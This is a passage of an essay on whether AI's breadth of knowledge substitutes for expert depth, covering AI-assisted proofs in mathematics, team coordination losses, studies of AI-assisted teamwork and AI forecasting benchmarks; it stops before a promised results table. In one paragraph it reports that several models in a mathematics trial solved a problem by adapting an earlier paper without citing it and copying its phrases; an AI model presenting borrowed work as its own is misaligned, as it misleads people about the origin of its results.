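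The idea starts from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Each one corresponds to the grid point (*a*, *b*). The numbers 5 and 13 are not prime among the Gaussian integers, because 5 is (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 is (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). To reach a point at distance √65, you multiply a factor of 5 by a factor of 13. Each prime has two factors to choose from, so it doubles the number of partners.

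The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, some extra numbers such as √5 or *i*, and everything you can make from them by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. In a suitable field of high degree, a single ordinary prime splits into many pairs of factors, and each pair offers another choice. So you can keep one prime, such as 101, and raise the degree instead of using larger and larger primes. The field's equivalents of whole numbers form a regular grid in a space of many dimensions, and the construction flattens a piece of that grid onto the plane.

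Fields of high degree also bring losses, which can easily cancel the gain. The model needed an infinite sequence of fields in which those losses stay under control, and number theorists already had one. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build it in the 1960s, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split in it. A counting argument similar to one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for a different purpose then gives enough points at the right distance.

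The question and the original grid came from geometry, and almost everything else from algebraic number theory. Coding theorists had already used the same sequences of fields to build grids in many dimensions. The new step was to let the degree of the fields grow in a problem about the plane.

The model proved that some arrangements have at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero that it did not calculate. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised it to 0.014. For a million points, *n*^1.014 is about 1.2 million, which is fewer pairs than a simple square grid gives. The improvement appears only in extremely large sets, but the conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

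### Why nobody had found it

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, gives four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to disprove the conjecture. She would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem and try seriously to disprove the conjecture, even though Erdős kept saying it was true. She would also have had to believe that generalising his grid to other number fields was worth a long effort, and to know enough class field theory, the part of number theory that deals with such sequences of fields, to see that existing theorems could complete the proof.

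Only the fourth condition is mainly about knowledge. The model met the first because OpenAI ran it on a collection of problems, which is breadth of coverage. The second required a willingness to go against accepted opinion, and the third required patience.

If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four. The real odds were probably worse, because the people who knew the problem and the people who knew the number theory were mostly different people. Among the nine commentators, for example, Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist known for combinatorics, says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Two others, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, have that background but had never come across the problem.

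Daniel Litt, who works in algebraic and arithmetic geometry, suggests two reasons why a famous problem might have a fairly short solution that everyone missed. The people working on it may have been convinced of a wrong answer, or the solution may need ideas from an area that most of them don't know. Both reasons apply here. He thinks this should make mathematicians uncomfortable, because it suggests that the pressure to specialise has kept them from finding good results.

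Wood believes that the nine of them, or people like them, could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. But somebody would have had to bring them together and persuade them to look for one, and nobody had a reason to. If she is right, the model had no knowledge that mathematicians as a group lacked, and its advantage was that one system had the number theory and was also working on the geometry problem. She made this judgement after seeing the answer, though, and her co-author Jacob Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

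### Knowledge without patience

Tsimerman's experience comes closest to testing what knowledge can do alone. He is a number theorist (he has since left academia for OpenAI) who had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields, so he came closer to meeting Bloom's conditions than almost anyone. He tried fields whose degree stayed within a fixed limit. He also considered letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It requires deciding how big the primes should be, how large a piece of the grid to take and how much splitting to demand, and each decision affects the others.

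Will Sawin explains why the natural first attempt would have discouraged an expert. You would take one field and use more and more primes, as Erdős did with the Gaussian integers. Whichever field you choose, you get exactly Erdős's result, with no sign that a field of higher degree would do better, so you have no reason to try a sequence of them. The gain appears only when you keep the primes fixed and increase the degree. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* similarly says that even the few people looking for a counterexample would probably not have followed such a tedious path without some sign of success.

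A mathematician would be unwise to spend a year on an idea they think has a 2 per cent chance of working, but a company can run a model on the same idea for a few hundred dollars. The model may therefore pursue unlikely ideas mostly because running it is cheap, and a much narrower model could do the same. But a model trained only on discrete geometry would not have drawn on the work of Golod and Shafarevich, however long it ran. The discovery needed both persistence and breadth, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

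The model's knowledge was also imperfect. It used a weaker version of the argument by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, so it had to balance several quantities delicately. Their published theorem would have made this unnecessary, as Alon and colleagues point out.

Willingness to doubt the experts is another separate factor. Shankar read the model's chain of thought and found that it spent most of its effort trying to construct a counterexample, moving quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics until it reached one that worked. By contrast, GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem when told that nobody knew the answer, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, noticed this and learned to write prompts that made the problem sound easier than it was.

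A possible drawback of wide reading is that a model learns what experts believe along with what they have proved. Most texts on unit distances say that Erdős was probably right. Quanta Magazine reports that in a later case, an AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. A solver who had read and trusted the paper would not have looked for that object.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

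Gowers proposes a way to measure how hard a proof is to find, which also helps to separate knowledge from patience. An expert gets a series of hints, coded as briefly as possible, until she can work out the proof. If the hints take *k* bits and she then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. The first term is 2^*k* because she could replace the hints by trying every possible series of that length. Ten bits of hints would mean about a thousand attempts, and 40 bits about a trillion.

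For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Telling someone whether to prove or disprove a conjecture takes only one bit, but Gowers argues that a surprising hint should count for more. He had thought about the problem a little and never considered disproving it. For an expert who thought Erdős's conjecture was 95 per cent likely to be true, the hint would be worth log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

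Gowers thinks that, with another fairly general hint, an expert would see the grid points as Gaussian integers and try to replace them with something similar. Sawin suggested a further hint to him, which was to use fields of increasing degree but keep the primes small. That might not be quite enough to finish the proof, but much of the rest was already in the literature. An expert needs no hint for that step if they know the relevant paper, and otherwise may need only a hint to look it up.

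On this measure, knowledge reduces *k*, and patience lets a solver handle a larger *k*. Each can partly replace the other, but inefficiently, since a solver who lacks ten bits' worth of knowledge needs about a thousand times as many attempts. A model with broad knowledge and plenty of computing power has both advantages.

Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof are fairly short. He thinks they would have to be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a closely related problem of Erdős's, which needed several surprising ideas. He had at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős right, which would probably have taken a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He concluded that AI might have an advantage on certain kinds of problem, because it has "an encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics" and wasted time is much less of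 a concern. It would find surprising connections as long as the proof wasn't too complex. He called this speculation, and bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

### Working through the list

In March 2026, Tao told Patel that AI excels at breadth and humans at depth. He was mostly talking about coverage, but his account of AI's successes on Erdős's problems is partly about knowledge. By then, AI tools had helped solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems on Bloom's list. Almost none of the 50 had any real literature. Typically, the solution combined an obscure technique with a result from elsewhere.

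Tao compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres in the dark, in a mountain range full of walls of unknown height. They could clear the low walls that nobody had got round to climbing, but they couldn't jump partway up a higher wall, hold on and continue from there. Three separate attempts to run leading models on every open problem had recently produced only minor observations and a few solutions that had already been published.

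Google DeepMind's results were similar. Quanta Magazine reports that in January a team used the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's list marked as open. It solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team solved nine of 353, or 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The forgotten solutions are the purest example of breadth of knowledge, since finding them took no new mathematics at all. People had missed them for decades, including one by Erdős himself. (On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced that an AI had solved a problem for the first time, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977.)

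Nobody has measured how a human expert would do on the same list, so we can't tell whether these success rates are low by comparison. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen of the problems over a long career, has stopped trying because AI now solves them.

Price's best-known success shows what breadth can contribute even within mathematics. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard series of moves. ChatGPT instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. Its proof was poor, and an expert had to work out what it meant.

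If models rely on knowledge in this way, they should do worse on problems that are further from anything in print. There is some evidence that they do. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, describes a trial in which ten mathematicians each supplied a problem they had solved but not yet published. The best of four AI systems solved six. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature in subject or method, and not necessarily harder. Several models solved one of the other problems by adapting an earlier paper without citing it, and copied some of its phrases. The trial took place in June and used only public models, which were well behind the best systems of the time.

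In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author sorted AI's results into two kinds, in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026). Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find one to the Jacobian conjecture. Others apply known techniques that experts on the problem didn't know of or hadn't thought to use. They put the result on unit distances in this second group. They had not yet seen an AI develop a substantial new theory to solve a problem, but they expected that to change, probably soon.

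In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) propose what they call a Copernican view of intelligence. People used to put human intelligence at the centre of the cognitive universe, as they once put the earth at the centre of the physical one. Klowden and Tao recommend treating human and artificial intelligence as two planets, alike in kind but different in many ways, rather than arguing about which is at the centre. On this view, whether a problem counts as deep may depend partly on what humans find hard. A problem that takes a person ten years because it crosses two specialties may be shallow for a model, while a step that any student would get right may be hard for it.

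Klowden and Tao also wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach of AI working alone. That was out of date within months, but the Copernican view doesn't depend on humans staying ahead in depth.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero), apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The closer the real parts of these zeros are to 1/2, the more evenly the primes are spread.

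*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a project in which Claude improved a longstanding result in August about the share of zeros that lie on the line. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only recombine what they have read.

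OpenAI's model went much further in October. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) describes the company's theorem that the zeta function and many related functions have no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians call a result of this kind the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. They had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but it didn't, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, who had helped to develop some of the techniques in the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

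This result is probably the best evidence that breadth still matters on very hard problems. As with the unit distance result, every part already existed and nobody had combined them, but here the parts were closer to one another and experts had certainly been trying. It also weakens Gowers's suggestion that models would succeed only where the proof was fairly simple, unless the hints for this proof also turn out to be short.

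In other cases, people supplied the approach and the model carried it out. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described related progress he had made with Alpöge. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that their work builds on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced blow-ups under rough forces. Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea.

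The origin of OpenAI's approach is less clear. Buckmaster says he learned in calls with the company that a whole team had worked on the problem, giving the model easier problems first and using an enormous amount of computing power. He says the team sent its first prompt after news of his work had reached OpenAI, but that he doesn't know how the model found its proof and isn't accusing anyone. In November, he and Alpöge announced a stronger solution.

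A smaller result shows the same division of labour more plainly. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) reports that its author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol produced the first proof, and the author then improved it. This reverses Tao's description from March, since the person contributed the broad idea and the model contributed the long chain of reasoning.

Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several checking programs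 to confirm every step within a day.

No one can reasonably call this proof shallow. It may be the longest chain of dependent steps that anyone has produced. A system that made one uncorrected mistake in every million lines would have had about a one in 24 million chance of writing 17 million lines without an error, so this system must have relied heavily on checking to catch mistakes as they arose. It also had to keep its partial results and build on them, because a proof of that length can't have come from a single jump of the kind Tao described.

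AI is no longer "broad but shallow" in mathematics. It may still be in fields without an automatic check, where an early mistake may go unnoticed for many steps.

Nobody knows how much breadth helped with the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more at the beginning. The quote doesn't show which of them had the key ideas, or whether those ideas came from other fields. Experts would normally find out by reading the proof, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it a "travesty of slop". McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that for now "we don't even know why the theorem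 is true". The proof could be another synthesis of known ideas, like the October result, or it could contain the kind of new theory that Schneier was waiting for.

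## Can one mind with many specialties replace a team of experts?

People cope with the growth of knowledge by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in teams. Each generation of inventors has more to learn than the last before it can add anything, a problem the economist Benjamin Jones calls the "burden of knowledge". Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, found that inventors were making their first inventions later in life, in narrower areas and in larger teams than their predecessors. Narrower specialists can do less alone, so he argues that innovation may get harder as knowledge accumulates.

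The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment must explain some of this, but mathematicians need very little equipment, and the share of their papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent over the same period. Other scientists also cite teams more. A team's paper in science or engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as a solo paper in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Leaving out authors' citations of their own work shrinks the advantage by only 5 to 10 per cent. (Some of the rest may be due to money, since a rich laboratory can afford both more staff and better experiments.)

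In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) examined the pairs of journals cited together in 17.9 million papers and checked whether each pair appeared more or less often than chance would predict. Papers that relied mostly on very familiar pairs but added a few unusual ones did best, with 9.1 per cent reaching the top 5 per cent for citations. The figure was 5.8 per cent for papers with the familiar base but no unusual pairs, 5.3 per cent for those with unusual pairs on a less familiar base, and 2.1 per cent for those with neither. Unusual pairs appeared in 49.7 per cent of papers by three or more people and 36.1 per cent of papers by solo authors.

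If citations are a fair guide, an unusual connection is worth most to someone who also knows an established field thoroughly. One person can rarely manage both, so scientists form teams. The burden of knowledge largely doesn't apply to a language model, because one training run covers every field at once. Whether the model can replace the team depends on how good it is in each field and on how much teams lose by working together.

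### What teams lose

Suppose a hospital wants to heat its buildings with water from a flooded coal mine. A geologist has to estimate how warm the water is, and a hydrologist has to estimate how fast the hospital can pump it. The hospital also needs a chemist, a mechanical engineer, a microbiologist, an architect, a lawyer and an accountant.

The chemist knows that iron in mine water clogs pipes once the water meets air. The engineer therefore keeps the mine water in a sealed loop and passes its heat to clean water, which loses a few degrees in the transfer. The microbiologist wants the hospital's hot water stored at 60°C, because the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease multiply in lukewarm water. Both decisions make the heat pump work harder, so the electricity bill goes up and the accountant's figures are wrong. None of this is difficult, but somebody has to explain it to the accountant,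 and the microbiologist may not realize that the accountant needs to know.

A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so eight people make 28 pairs and twenty make 190. Most pairs on the hospital's team will have little to discuss, but which ones is hard to know in advance.

A team can also have the right expert and fail to use her. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), a study of teamwork at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, cites research showing that a team has to work out where its knowledge is, notice where the task needs it, and then get it there. The company's executives also said that researchers and commercial staff had trouble finding times to meet and had different cultures.

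A single model doesn't need to arrange meetings or translate jargon. It may still fail to connect the bacteria with the electricity bill if it answers immediately, because models often fail to combine facts without written reasoning. But it can work through the consequences in writing before it answers.

### Eight fields at once

Assume that the hospital's project has eight parts, one for each specialty, and fails if any part is wrong. An expert is right 95 per cent of the time in her own field and 30 per cent of the time in the other seven. A model is right 80 per cent of the time in all eight. If mistakes in different parts are independent, the chances of success are:

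| Who does the work | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.95 × 0.3⁷ | 0.02% |
| One model | 0.8⁸ | 17% |
| Eight experts, no coordination losses | 0.95⁸ | 66% |
| Eight experts, 28 conversations that each succeed 95% of the time | 0.95³⁶ | 16% |

The model does about 800 times better than the lone expert, although she easily beats it in her own field. The team does four times better than the model if its members coordinate perfectly. Under the harsh assumption that all 28 pairs of experts must exchange essential information, and that each conversation has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the team falls slightly behind the model. If the work instead passes from one expert to the next, with seven handovers, the team stays ahead until about 18 per cent of handovers fail.

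A team can also lose its lead over a single model if the manager chooses the wrong experts. A hospital manager may hire a hydrologist who knows about rivers without realising that the job calls for one who knows about mines. If a badly chosen expert is right only 30 per cent of the time, the team loses its lead when the manager chooses badly for more than 23 per cent of the positions, even with perfect communication.

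The team may also need months to write a plan, whereas a model could write several in a day, at about an hour each. Six independent attempts, each with a 17 per cent chance of being right, would give a 67 per cent chance that at least one is right, about the same as the team's. This helps only if someone can tell which plan is right before the drilling starts. The attempts also won't be independent, because they all use the same weights. If the model hasn't learned a rule about pumping licences, it will probably get that part wrong all six times.

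Correlated mistakes can also help. If the model's errors in different fields always fell on the same projects, it would get everything right in 80 per cent of projects instead of 17 per cent, and the team's chance would rise from 66 to 95 per cent. Real errors are probably somewhere in between, since some projects are harder than others in every respect.

The assumption that the model is equally good at everything is the least realistic one. Suppose instead that it is right 95 per cent of the time in six of the fields and only half the time in hydrology and law. Its chance of success is about 18 per cent, almost the same as before. But hiring just a hydrologist and a lawyer now raises it to 66 per cent, with far fewer conversations than eight experts would need. The hospital has to know which two fields are weak, though, and that is hard to find out when the model's guesses sound confident.

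### Pairs and chatbots at Procter & Gamble

Between May and July 2024, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran one-day workshops in which Procter & Gamble staff developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care and grooming. The researchers randomly assigned 791 people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Human experts graded the proposals without knowing who had produced them or how.

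Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A human partner therefore added almost nothing to the scores of people who already had the chatbot. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pair without AI did better than about 60 per cent of individuals without AI, and the average individual with AI did better than about 64 per cent of them.

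The chatbot also seems to have supplied some of the expertise that people working alone lacked. Without AI, researchers who worked alone proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Among people who rarely worked on new products, pairs without AI did only 0.02 standard deviations better than individuals without AI, while individuals with AI did 0.32 better. These estimates are imprecise because the groups are smaller, but the pattern is what you would expect if a second person helps mainly by knowing something the first does not.

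People with AI wrote proposals of nearly 900 words on average, compared with about 380 for those who worked alone without it, and graders may have rewarded the extra detail. The task also ended with a proposal, and in the study of research ideas by Si and his colleagues, AI's ideas lost their advantage once people carried them out. Replacing one colleague from one other department is also much easier than replacing seven specialists. On the other hand, GPT-4 was far weaker than current models.

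The pairs without AI were better at judging their own ideas. Everyone had to write down five ideas and develop one, and these pairs picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI and 20 per cent for a random choice. The people with AI still ended up with better ideas, because all five of theirs tended to be better.

### One model with several job titles

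James Zou of Stanford University and John Pak of the research institute Biohub tried replacing most of a research team. *The Virtual Lab* explains that science often benefits from interdisciplinary teams, but most scientists don't have access to experts in several fields. In their system, one language model agent played a principal investigator and set the agenda. Other agents played specialists such as an immunologist and a machine learning expert, and a critic looked for mistakes. People gave high-level feedback. The agents' meetings took five to ten minutes each, according to IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery*.

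Zou and Pak asked AI agents to design new nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes how the agents started from four known nanobodies, used existing protein-design programs to evaluate mutations, and arrived at 92 candidates. The agents designed and ran this procedure in a few days, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job done quickly*, in which Pak calls it "quite creative" but also "very reasonable". In laboratory tests, more than 90 per cent of the candidates bound to the original virus, but this is less impressive because the four starting nanobodies were already known to target it. Binding to the newer variants was harder, and two of the 92 candidates showed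 promise.

This is good evidence that a language model can cover the specialties needed for such a project, with people to steer it and test the results, but it doesn't show that the job titles helped. Google's AI co-scientist also divides its work among agents. The natural comparison for both systems is a single agent with the same tools and computing power.

Researchers have made such comparisons on simpler tasks. In 2024, Qineng Wang and colleagues found that a single model with a well-written prompt did almost as well on reasoning tests as the best discussions among several agents. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert did not generally make it better at factual questions. This makes sense, because telling a model that it is a hydrologist doesn't change its weights. The instruction may lead the model to consider groundwater, but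 it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

Dividing the work can still help for other reasons. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a group of agents with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every group they tried did 39 to 70 per cent worse than the single agent, so artificial teams apparently have coordination losses, as human teams do.

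### How a model can outdo the people it learned from

A model trained to imitate people can outperform the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in records of online games, using only players below a certain rating and without giving the models the rules. Models trained on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached a rating of about 1500.

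Suppose that in a tricky position, 40 out of 100 players find the right move, and the other 60 split evenly among six blunders. A model that imitates this mixture will play the right move 40 per cent of the time. But the right move is the most popular one, so a model that always picks the likeliest move will play it every time. Always picking the likeliest move amounts to taking a vote among the players. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely options, and the models in the experiment outperformed the players they learned from only when the temperature was low.

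The vote works because weak players make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves were less varied, so there were fewer random errors to remove. The researchers stress that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* goes further, arguing that such a model is best seen as a way of organising the knowledge of many people, rather than as a reasoner in its own right.

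That was a reasonable reading of the chess results, but it can't explain what models have done since. For example, a vote among mathematicians on the unit distance problem would have upheld Erdős's false conjecture.

Voting is also a poor way to acquire eight specialties. Most people who mention mine water are not experts on licences to pump it, and they may share the same misconception. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how a model can do better by learning from the right people. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and created artificial experts, each correct about a small part of them and wrong about the rest. They then trained a small language model on paragraphs from all the experts.

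When each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, the model could still get nearly all of them right. This required many experts with different specialties who wrote mostly about what they knew. No expert labelled her reliable statements, but the correct answers appeared more often because the people who knew a subject wrote about it more. In the real world, lawyers write more about law than chemists do, so a model can learn accurate law and accurate chemistry from different people. It will do worse on subjects where amateurs write more than experts.

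The hospital also needs conclusions that no single expert has written down. Abreu and colleagues tested a very simple version of this, with questions that required one fact from each of two specialties. The model recalled the separate facts almost perfectly but was much worse at combining them. It got 34 per cent of the questions right when it answered immediately, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies, and more than 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step.

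### When the advisers make the same mistakes

Suppose three consultants each know all eight of the hospital's fields as well as the model does, and settle every part of the project by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time in each field, and the project's chance of success rises from 17 to 42 per cent. If half of each consultant's errors come from a blind spot that all three share, the chance rises only to 33 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 17 per cent.

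When one copy of a model lacks a fact, the other copies usually lack it too. Using models from different companies should help, but less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

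Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 25 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Si's team found similar repetition in a model's research ideas. This may not matter to a company that wants one good idea, but if every company in an industry asks the same few models, they may all get the same idea.

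Human experts aren't fully independent either. They read the same textbooks, and the mathematicians who trusted Erdős were all wrong for 80 years. Still, a hydrologist and an engineer have trained in different departments and seen different projects fail, so when they disagree, the hospital learns that something needs checking. Telling a model to act as a critic is often worthwhile because it can catch slips in reasoning, but it can't detect a missing fact that its own weights also lack.

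Experts can also be held responsible for their mistakes. An engineer who signs off on the hospital's heating system may lose her licence if it fails, so she has a reason to check the calculations and to refuse if the manager wants to cut corners. A model might well be more careful than a tired engineer, but it has no licence to lose, and a person would still have to accept responsibility for its plan. That person would have to know enough to judge the plan, so the hospital would still need at least some of the specialists.

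Broad models may therefore make teams smaller rather than replace them. In mathematics, they could also make new kinds of teams possible. Mathematicians have traditionally had to choose a problem, plan an approach, carry it out, check it and write it up themselves. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* reports Tao's view that AI and formal proof-checking could fill the gaps in a collaboration, so people could specialise in one of these jobs.

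Tao adds that how much work you can usefully give to AI depends on how strictly you can check the results. The hospital can check the accountant's sums in an afternoon. It won't know whether the water flow estimate was right until it has paid for the drilling, so the hydrologist is probably the last expert it should replace.

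## Does wide knowledge improve forecasts and strategic judgement?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to put probabilities on political and economic events, and then waited to see what happened. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 experts. The specialists turned out to be "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps", in the words of Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

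Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas, whom he called foxes, made better forecasts than hedgehogs, who explained everything by one big idea. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in subjects they knew well.

Tetlock's finding is weaker evidence for breadth than it seems, because he sorted people by how they thought, not by how many subjects they had studied. A model could know every subject and still forecast like one of his hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea. He also found that a modest amount of knowledge was enough, since experts did about as well outside their own fields as inside them. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends will continue, did better than the experts in both cases.

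Tetlock later ran a team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies and found a small group of volunteers who predicted events consistently well. He called them superforecasters, and they are now the usual human benchmark for AI forecasting.

### What breadth could contribute

Suppose world rice prices jump, and a forecaster has to estimate how likely each of ten exporting countries is to ban exports. She might start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. If 40 per cent of exporters banned exports in past price spikes, she could give each of the ten a 40 per cent chance.

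Other fields help her tell the countries apart. A meteorologist knows where the rains are likely to fail, and a political scientist knows which governments are about to face angry voters. A historian may remember that India restricted rice exports in 2023, the year before a general election. A model with broad knowledge could supply the base rate, the causes and the historical parallel by itself.

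The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, so it can show how much wide knowledge improves them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

If four of the ten countries ban exports, a forecaster who said 40 per cent for all of them scores 0.36 on each of those four and 0.16 on each of the other six, an average of 0.24. That is hardly better than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50 per cent, although 40 per cent was exactly the right average. If she also knew that the rains had failed in five of the countries, she might say 80 per cent for those and 0 for the rest. Her score would then be 0.08 if all four bans were among the five dry countries.

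Knowledge improves a forecaster's score only when it helps distinguish cases that will turn out differently. Knowing the chemistry of rice starch would not help the forecaster do this. Tetlock's specialists may have gained so little from their extra expertise because it didn't help them do this either.

### How good are AI forecasters?

In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news, had language models write several forecasts and averaged them. Its Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.18, against 0.15 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting websites. Expert forecasters also beat the best language model on *ForecastBench* (2024), a regularly updated test of 1,000 questions about future events.

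The gap between AI systems and superforecasters had probably closed by July 2026, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is president. The best system on the benchmark came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

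Harford reports the October scores on the institute's own index, where 100 is perfect and saying 50 per cent every time earns 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models with no special tuning just over 61. Even the best forecasters are far from perfect. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to every event that happened and a 31.1 per cent chance to every event that didn't, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10.

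The comparison has a serious weakness because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but admits that the adjustment gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim of parity depends on this fixed 2024 baseline. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

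ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask how published figures, such as share prices, will change, which suits a system that can look up a lot of data quickly. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off events. In spring 2026 superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters by July.

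The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgement. But forecasters can see the current market price when they answer. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A system with no knowledge of the world could therefore have outscored most of them by copying the market price.

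Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people and AI on the same questions at the same time. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The results from 2024 onwards, as given by Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, are:

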